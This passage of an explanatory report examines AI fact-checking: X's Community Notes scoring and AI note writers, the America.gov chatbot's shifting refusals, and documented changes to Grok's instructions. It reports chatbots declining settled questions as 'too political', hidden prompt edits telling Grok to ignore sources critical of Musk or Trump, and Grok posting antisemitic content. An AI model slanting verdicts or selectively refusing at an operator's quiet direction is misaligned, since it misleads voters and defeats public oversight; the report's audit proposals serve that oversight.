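Leniency accounts for people who rate nearly everything helpful. The last part accounts for politics. If a rater and a note lean the same way, their viewpoints have the same sign, so the product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating than if they lean in opposite directions. Software searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. Nobody enters anyone's politics, but the viewpoints the software finds line up closely with left and right, as Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

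Only a note's helpfulness counts towards its display. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), its helpfulness score currently has to reach 0.40, and its viewpoint score has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A few other conditions apply, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings.

Suppose the same 100 people rate two notes under the governor's post about unemployment. Of these raters, 70 are right-leaning (viewpoint +1) and 30 are left-leaning (viewpoint −1). Suppose also that they are all equally lenient and that the overall average is 0.2.

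| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 70 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Total "helpful" ratings | 70% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint | +0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

A majority vote would treat the notes equally. For Note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for right-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for left-leaning ones, which matches their ratings exactly. Politics explains most of Note A's support, so its helpfulness stays at 0.30, compared with 0.50 for Note B, whose support politics doesn't explain at all.

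The real scores would be slightly lower, because the formula also keeps a note's helpfulness low until enough people have rated it. Laprevotte calculates that this works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With 100 real ratings, Note A would score about 0.27 and Note B about 0.45. If only 20 people had rated Note B, with the same proportions in favour, it would score about 0.33 and stay hidden until it had roughly 40 ratings.

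This protects readers from notes that a handful of friends have pushed up, but it also means X holds back many good notes because they have too few ratings. Oddly, an extra "helpful" rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower its score, because the formula attributes most of that support to politics.

### How AI notes do with the raters

Li and Bakker, two MIT researchers, ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The second model wrote no note for 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 7% because there was too little evidence. The system submitted 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

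Among politically neutral raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was nearly the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Even the larger advantages were modest. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note scored higher in 54% of the rest.

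X nevertheless displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, against 18.0% of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so where a post had both types of note, the human one usually came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the formula penalises notes with few ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18) but were not clearly more likely to be displayed.

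The R Street Institute found the opposite pattern in display rates when it compared all the AI-written and human-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

| Share of notes | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, all subjects (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, political notes (R Street Institute) | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Displayed, notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
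| Rejected as not helpful, all subjects (R Street Institute) | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Rejected as not helpful, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference in display rates. Human notes on the posts that the MIT system picked were displayed about twice as often as human notes in general. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already asked to have corrected, while volunteers also write about obscure posts that few raters will see. Nearly 18% of the human notes also said the post was accurate, and X never displays those. Leaving them out raises the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.8%.

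The same caution applies to the figures for political notes, which the institute identified by keywords. Even so, the choice of posts alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost three to one. Raters criticised AI notes less often for opinion, speculation and bias, the faults most likely to keep the other side from supporting a political note. Together, the studies suggest that raters find AI notes at least as acceptable as the average volunteer's, and probably more so on politics.

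### Approval is not accuracy

A high helpfulness score means that people with different politics approved of a note, not that any of them checked it. Suppose a neutrally worded note on the governor's claim links to the state labour department but quotes the rate for the wrong month. Raters of both parties may well find it helpful, because the mistake favours nobody and only someone who opens the link will see it. Bridging would not filter out this note, because it screens only for one-sided support.

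Approval and accuracy often go together. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about Covid vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, on a subject with plentiful medical evidence, so the study is weaker evidence that AI notes about an hour-old election rumour would be accurate.

AI writers also learn what raters like. X's team trained one of its two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. One filter estimates whether raters will approve a draft, and another compares the draft with 200 recent notes that raters had accepted or turned down. This training mostly rewards good habits such as citing sources and avoiding opinion, but it would also reward a convincing mistake. At least one filter checks the evidence itself by comparing a post's pictures with screenshots of the pages that the note cites.

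Nobody seems to have measured how often Community Notes raters or newsroom editors approve a wrong AI draft. Studies of pilots and doctors have long found that people check a usually reliable system less carefully as they come to trust it, and raters and editors may do the same. In the MIT trial, critics tagged AI notes as "incorrect" about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). This suggests that obvious errors were no more common in the AI notes, but the tags don't capture errors that raters missed.

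A newsroom could cheaply test how well its editors catch errors by adding known ones to some drafts. X couldn't safely do this in public, but it could have professional fact-checkers review a random sample of the AI notes it displays. Its scoring data, which anyone can download, would make the sample easy to draw.

Raters do not approve every AI note. According to the R Street Institute, they gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, against 42.4% for human notes. Many of the rejected notes were factually correct but answered a joke or disputed a detail that the post wasn't about. In one case, an AI writer correctly noted that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had said there. Human review works well against this kind of failure because people quickly see when a correction misses the point.

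People can do more than vote. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions written up to early May, on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. Notes generally became more helpful with revision, and the largest gains came from suggestions that disputed the draft's main claim. Helpfulness here again means the raters' score, but a reviewer who disputes the main claim has at least considered whether it is true.

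Too few volunteers took part, however. Collaborative notes took longer to be accepted or rejected than notes written by people or AI alone, and X displayed fewer of them. Most collaborative notes were on posts that had no other note, so some filled gaps in coverage.

Volunteers and journalists also have different ideas of what a note is for. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reported on how Meta's crowd-written notes did in their first nationwide election, the US midterms. The notes covered politicians' claims, which Meta's professional fact-checking programme had exempted. But a note that adds a comment or some background can win approval without settling whether the politician's claim was true.

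### Accurate notes that nobody sees

Raters can also keep a correct note from the public. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded one group of candidates a minute before the other. The county's records showed that Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration publicly called the claim false.

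DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, and X displayed none of them. The notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked. DiResta concludes that a faction determined to believe a falsehood can in effect veto its correction.

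Better drafting wouldn't have solved this. AI bots wrote 13 of the 60 notes, and those failed along with the rest. In one AI draft, the Collaborative Notes tool confirmed that the screenshot was genuine but wrongly wrote that Pratt had received no votes in that batch. It later corrected the note, and the wrong version never reached consensus. The bridging rule also blocked eight notes arguing that the rumour was true. A simple majority vote might have let the correct notes through, but it could also let through a partisan falsehood.

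Similar failures occurred outside Los Angeles. In October 2026 NewsGuard identified posts on X that made false claims about the midterms. Only 13 displayed a note, and 93.1% went unflagged, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). If the percentage refers to posts, the sample contained about 188. Because every post in the sample was false, the audit measures only missed falsehoods. The published figures also don't include how many posts had an accurate draft note waiting for approval.

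Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about US elections (74%) displayed no accurate note, Fortune (2024) reported. The two groups chose their posts differently, so the figures don't establish that X got worse. In both samples, most election falsehoods went uncorrected, before AI writers joined and after they had come to write about half of the displayed notes.

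Other notes fail because too few people rate them. In practice, a note needs at least 10 ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision in June 2026 had fewer. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every condition except the helpfulness score, and found that about a third would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. But among the older notes in this third, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

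AI drafting adds to the queue of notes waiting for volunteers' ratings, although X's AI writer limits this by deleting drafts that early raters dislike. In June 2026, it used 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of the displayed notes. Speed is harder to improve, because a model can write a draft in minutes but volunteers still have to rate it. In the R Street Institute's data, notes that reached a decision took a median of 6.0 hours if an AI had written them and 6.3 hours if a person had.

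Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings, counting support and opposition on each side, are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already displayed. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule would have added 35,945 notes to those displayed, and a sample of Community Notes volunteers rated the additions about as highly as the notes that only X's system had chosen. Notes that both systems displayed would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner. This looks like a worthwhile improvement for notes that lack ratings, but it would probably do little for the Los Angeles notes, which faced strong opposition from one side.

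Organised groups can create such opposition deliberately. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that had been rated helpful within about three hours. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. The magazine found at least 20 similar appeals from that channel and one other. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they target.

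When an official record settles a claim, such as a vote count, a platform doesn't need cross-party agreement. It could link to the county's results under every post that repeats the rumour, or show a professional fact-checker's finding without having users vote on it. PolitiFact had debunked the Pratt rumour, but its check didn't appear under the posts. Some readers would dismiss the check as biased, which is the problem Community Notes was meant to solve, but they could still see the evidence. Bridging is better suited to disputes about context and framing, where no single record gives the answer.

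Human approval also protects less than it seems to when drafts are visible before the vote, because people can share screenshots of them, as they did with the "No Kings" note. X could reduce that risk by putting a large "not approved" mark across every draft.

### Are the bots replacing the volunteers?

People can control what X publishes only if enough of them keep taking part. The evidence on whether AI writers drive them away is mixed. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote half of the visible notes in May 2026, and it describes the bots as replacing the community's human members. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant bots.

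The R Street Institute disagrees that AI notes are replacing human ones. Volunteers kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI output grew from 93 notes a month to more than 8,000. Miller and colleagues also say the AI notes add to the human ones. Of the posts that displayed a note in June 2026, 42% had no human draft and 30% had no AI draft.

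The 42% figure is not conclusive, because some of those posts might have had a human note if the AI had been slower. X's AI writer submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts that it and someone else both covered, and a volunteer who opens a post and finds a decent draft has little reason to write another. Miller and colleagues work for the company that built the writer, and their interpretation favours it.

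Their own numbers suggest a modest loss of human-written notes. They report that the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% between September 2025, just before AI writers joined, and September 2026. For every 100 notes displayed per day before, 186 were displayed afterwards. X's writer produced 52% of displayed notes in June. If it had the same share in September, it wrote about 97 of the 186, leaving at most 89 by people, at least a tenth fewer than before. On this rough estimate, AI added far more notes than it displaced.

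The loss could have other causes, such as users turning to Grok's replies, or human notes losing ratings to AI ones. X could find out by holding back AI drafts from a random tenth of posts for a few hours and counting how many notes volunteers write on those posts. It should count ratings too. Volunteers who stop writing notes can still block a bad AI note by rating it, but if they also stop rating, a smaller and possibly more partisan group will decide which notes appear.

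## Who controls the verdict

A checker could be right every time it gives a verdict and still tilt an election. Suppose each party makes 100 false claims during a campaign. The checker calls all 100 of one party's claims false, but only 60 of the other's, and declines to judge the remaining 40 because they are "too political". All its verdicts are accurate, yet voters see 100 corrections of one party and 60 of the other.

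Whoever runs a widely used checker can influence its verdicts in several ways. An operator can change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, which users normally can't see. The operator can also choose which websites the search tool favours, train the model further on examples of its choosing, or replace the model overnight. Even a few errors could sway an election. A checker might be wrong about only one claim in 1,000, but that claim could be a governor's unemployment figure in the last week of her campaign.

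Readers would probably not notice if a verdict changed, because each of them sees one answer and has no earlier version to compare it with. People in experiments also tended to follow a bot's verdict even when it was wrong.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website where an AI chatbot answers questions using official federal sources. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who led the project, said Grok and Google's Gemini had helped develop it.

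The America.gov chatbot contradicted President Trump on its first day. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that it told the Associated Press that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the 2020 result. CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found that it also rejected Trump's claims about grocery prices and $21 trillion in investment, according to *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (Raw Story, 2026). *Trump's Government Chatbot Contradicts His Claims* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of similar contradictions on election fraud and immigration.

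Then the answers changed several times in two days.

| When | What users got | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | A correction of Trump's claim about grocery prices | Legum |
| During Trump's launch speech | Refusals on the 2020 election, his impeachments and his felony convictions | Weissert |
| That afternoon | A refusal on grocery prices | Legum |
| That evening | Answers to such questions again | Legum |
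| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Refusals for some users, answers for others | Lotz |
| That afternoon | Answers again | Lotz |

The last two rows come from *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), a report for the news site Axios. On 30 September, Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot so that it no longer debunked the president. His examples included a question about inflation that it had answered the day before. But the news agency AFP got a clear debunking of a similar inflation claim that same day, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both reports can be right, because the responses varied with the hour, the user and the wording.

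The White House didn't say whether anyone had changed the settings. It told news organisations that the site "will continue to be updated" to give accurate information. The General Services Administration, the federal agency that Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails, did not immediately respond, and the chatbot did not reveal its instructions when asked. Fortune nevertheless ran the Associated Press story under a headline saying that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, though the story reported only that the answers had changed.

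Inconsistent answers can have innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that some questions may fall right at the model's threshold for being too political, so it sometimes answers them and sometimes refuses. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. Lotz got refusals on three subjects in the morning (the 2020 winner, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace) and answers on all three in the afternoon. If each response had been an independent coin toss, that sequence would occur about once in 64 tries. Something probably affected all three questions, such as new instructions, a switch from one model to the other or a batch of stored answers, but outsiders can't tell which. Rumman Chowdhury, who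 runs an organisation that evaluates AI, told Lotz that the guardrails could also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants.

Even the innocent explanations for the chatbot's refusal to say who won an election involve a political decision. The chatbot classed the question as "political commentary", although the result is in official records. Such a refusal never counts as an error, so it spares the government embarrassment without lowering the chatbot's accuracy.

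Asking the site the same 50 questions every hour, and putting them to Gemini and Grok directly, could have narrowed down the cause. If both models kept answering while the site refused, the site's own instructions or filters would be the likely reason. The government plans to let people complete forms and applications through the site from early 2027, so many more may soon use it.

### Changes to Grok

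Elon Musk has openly intervened in Grok. The Daily Beast reported that in mid-2025 he announced several changes after answers he disliked, including one that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. When Grok stated that right-wing violence had become more frequent and deadly than left-wing attacks, Musk called it a "major fail" and accused the bot of "parroting legacy media".

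Three changes made to Grok's instructions in 2025 are public, as are the explanations from xAI, the Musk company that built it. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that early that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before employees could change them and monitor the bot around the clock.

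In early July xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the instruction, apologised, and blamed outdated code that for 16 hours had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

If xAI's first two explanations are true, a single employee could change political answers for every user without a colleague's agreement. Both changes also suited Musk, who had promoted the South African claim himself. People caught all three changes because they were clumsy, such as the one that made the bot bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. An instruction to be slightly more sceptical of one party's statistics would not attract attention, so the known cases don't show how often subtler changes occur.

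Owners have often failed to get the answers they want, though. Truth Social, whose parent company's largest owner is Trump, added an AI search tool in 2025 that soon contradicted him on core policies, according to The Independent's *Trump’s new AI chatbot keeps fact-checking him*. Grok kept contradicting Musk, and it rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. A model trained on a vast range of text tends to return to the mainstream answer, and crudely instructing it to do otherwise can produce obvious nonsense. This is some protection for now, but it will weaken as companies get better at training models for particular purposes.

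### The accounts that X runs

X has a version of Grok trained specifically to write Community Notes. In May 2026, when eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, Indicator described the people behind such accounts as "hobbyists and researchers". In June the R Street Institute noted that X hadn't disclosed who operated them.

In the autumn, X's engineers published a paper and code for their Community Writer, along with a list of its accounts. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2026) report in *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* that Community Writer's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September and 55% of all notes that X displayed. Because the same system wrote 52% of the displayed notes in June, most of the eight accounts in Indicator's May count were probably X's too. Hobbyists and researchers also run AI note writers, but they have much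 less power than the May article suggested.

DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X created the programme to let its users make decisions about misinformation and has now taken much of that power back. They acknowledge that volunteers with differing views must still approve every note. They also consider whether X's notes are better, but find that about 9% are rated "helpful", in line with other leading AI writers. They attribute X's advantage to scale and access, since it can use Grok and search its own posts for free while outsiders have to pay. DiResta has a stake in this because she runs a rival note writer, but the difference in cost is clear.

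X doesn't seem to have answered the article directly. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, had told Indicator in May that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". He also co-wrote the engineers' paper, which addresses part of the criticism. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer runs separately from the company's internal systems, uses only the public interface and must earn its quota of notes like any other writer.

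Each account can submit at most 500 notes a day, but a developer can submit more by opening several accounts. X's system submitted about 1,400 notes a day in June this way, though few other developers could afford to use the full quota on several accounts.

X also has the most influence over which drafted notes reach volunteers. According to the published numbers, its system drafted notes about 240,000 times over four weeks in June and submitted about 40,000 of them, of which volunteers approved about 3,600. X's own filters therefore discarded about five of every six drafts before any volunteer saw them. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked whether the filters discard more drafts about one party than the other. Volunteers can vote down a slanted note that X submits, but they can replace a discarded draft only if they notice the gap and write the note themselves.

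X has published the prompts for the system's writing models and filters. But the short prompt for the specially trained Grok reveals little about that model, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from its training. When both writing models produce an acceptable note, the system submits the specially trained model's version and adds the other on only a tenth of posts.

### Governments and official truth

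States also want this influence. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, argues that they increasingly treat control over verification as part of their sovereignty. He starts from human fact-checking, which authoritarian governments have already copied. Russia's "War on Fakes" project uses the language of fact-checking to endorse official claims and dismiss others as manipulation, and a state-sponsored Global Fact-Checking Network imitates the International Fact-Checking Network. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government cited AI-modified protest pictures as evidence that the protests were staged.

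Asmolov argues that language models make such control easier because they move the judgement from many visible people to a few opaque systems that users take to be neutral. Anyone can see volunteers disagree about a note, but when a developer removes a subject from a model's training data, the model's answer changes without a visible dispute.

China's DeepSeek often replies that sensitive Chinese subjects are beyond its scope. Journalists found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censored questions about the war in Ukraine and Chinese domestic politics, while Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics. Russian models tended to refuse, citing neutrality or limited information, while Chinese models more often repeated the official account. American models have also given distorted answers to sensitive questions asked in Chinese, so censored text can affect a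 model even when its developer didn't intend it to.

Asmolov expects the problem to grow as countries build "sovereign" models under national control. The Russian government has begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Democracies usually want sovereign models to be independent of foreign companies, but he fears that national checkers will still end up with incompatible versions of the facts. He calls the evidence partial, and some of it is statements of intent. For example, the head of the Russian state news agency TASS says that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI, but that doesn't prove that any such system works.

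Democratic governments can also influence the verdict. In July 2025 Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, so the government now judges whether its suppliers' models are neutral. The order lets a supplier show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt, but the government's own chatbot will not reveal its instructions. Both this chatbot and the Russian models cite neutrality when they refuse, though the causes may be quite different.

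Asmolov proposes that AI lay out competing interpretations and the assumptions behind them instead of acting as a judge. He thinks this would make it less useful to governments that want a single official answer. The approach suits disputes about values and causes, but on a question like who won an election, a list of perspectives would make a settled fact look open. Asmolov insists that recognising several interpretations doesn't make every claim equally valid, but a government that controls a model also controls which perspectives it lists.

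### What would expose a tilted checker

Defenders of LLM fact-checkers reply that human fact-checkers have owners and leanings too, which is fair as far as ownership goes. American conservatives have long accused professional fact-checkers of liberal bias, as Fortune (2025) noted, and Asmolov's Russian examples include newsroom-style outlets with no ties to an AI company. But a newsroom's verdicts stay in a public archive where anyone can count how it treats each party, and slanting them takes the cooperation of reporters and editors who might object or talk to the press. A chatbot's private answers leave no public archive, and one person can change its instructions.

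Several safeguards already exist in part.

| Safeguard | Where it exists | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Grok, Anthropic's Claude apps and X's note writer, but not America.gov | A direct order to favour someone | Slant from training, or from instructions that the operator hasn't published |
| Open data and scoring code | X's Community Notes | Which posts get notes, and how many each account writes | Discarded drafts and the owners of accounts |
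| Comparing rival models | Anywhere people can reach several | One company's departure from the rest | A slant they all share |
| Asking the same questions repeatedly | Occasional projects, such as Full Fact's ten-week trial | Sudden changes and new refusals | A slant that was there from the start |

Open data has been the most productive of these. It let the R Street Institute compare seven months of AI and human notes without X's permission, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* uses it to follow the share of notes that AI accounts write. Indicator reports that Meta and TikTok have copied the programme without being as open about data. But even though X's data was public, outsiders didn't learn who ran the biggest accounts until X released its list. A rule requiring every AI note writer to name its operator would have closed that gap. Some already disclose more. *World's First AI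 Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, gives the full prompt of an independent note writer and names the people and organisations that funded it.

The easiest way for an ordinary reader to check a verdict is to compare answers from rival models. An article on Brewminate describes putting Trump's most repeated claims to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity, and at least three of the five rejected every one. The article overstates the case by calling the systems "completely independent", because models from different companies share many errors and search much the same web. Comparison is more useful for spotting a suspect verdict than for confirming one. If four models confirm the governor's unemployment figure and the fifth rejects it, the fifth needs a closer look. In a country that bans foreign models, most people would be unable to make this comparison.

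Publishing the instructions lets outsiders follow each revision, and it would have exposed the February 2025 line about Musk and Trump to anyone who read them. But readers have to trust that the published file is the one in use. xAI blamed old code for the trouble in July 2025, two months after it promised to publish its prompts.

Repeated questioning tests the product itself without relying on its owner's account, and it is the only one of these checks that would reliably catch a checker that selectively declines to judge claims. Smaller slants take more questions to detect. If a checker declined to judge 5% of one party's claims and 15% of the other's, a test with about 140 claims from each party would usually detect the difference. If the figures were 5% and 7%, the test would need about 2,200 from each. Few outside groups could run a test that size every week, but the operator has millions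 of real questions in its logs and could measure the gap in a day.
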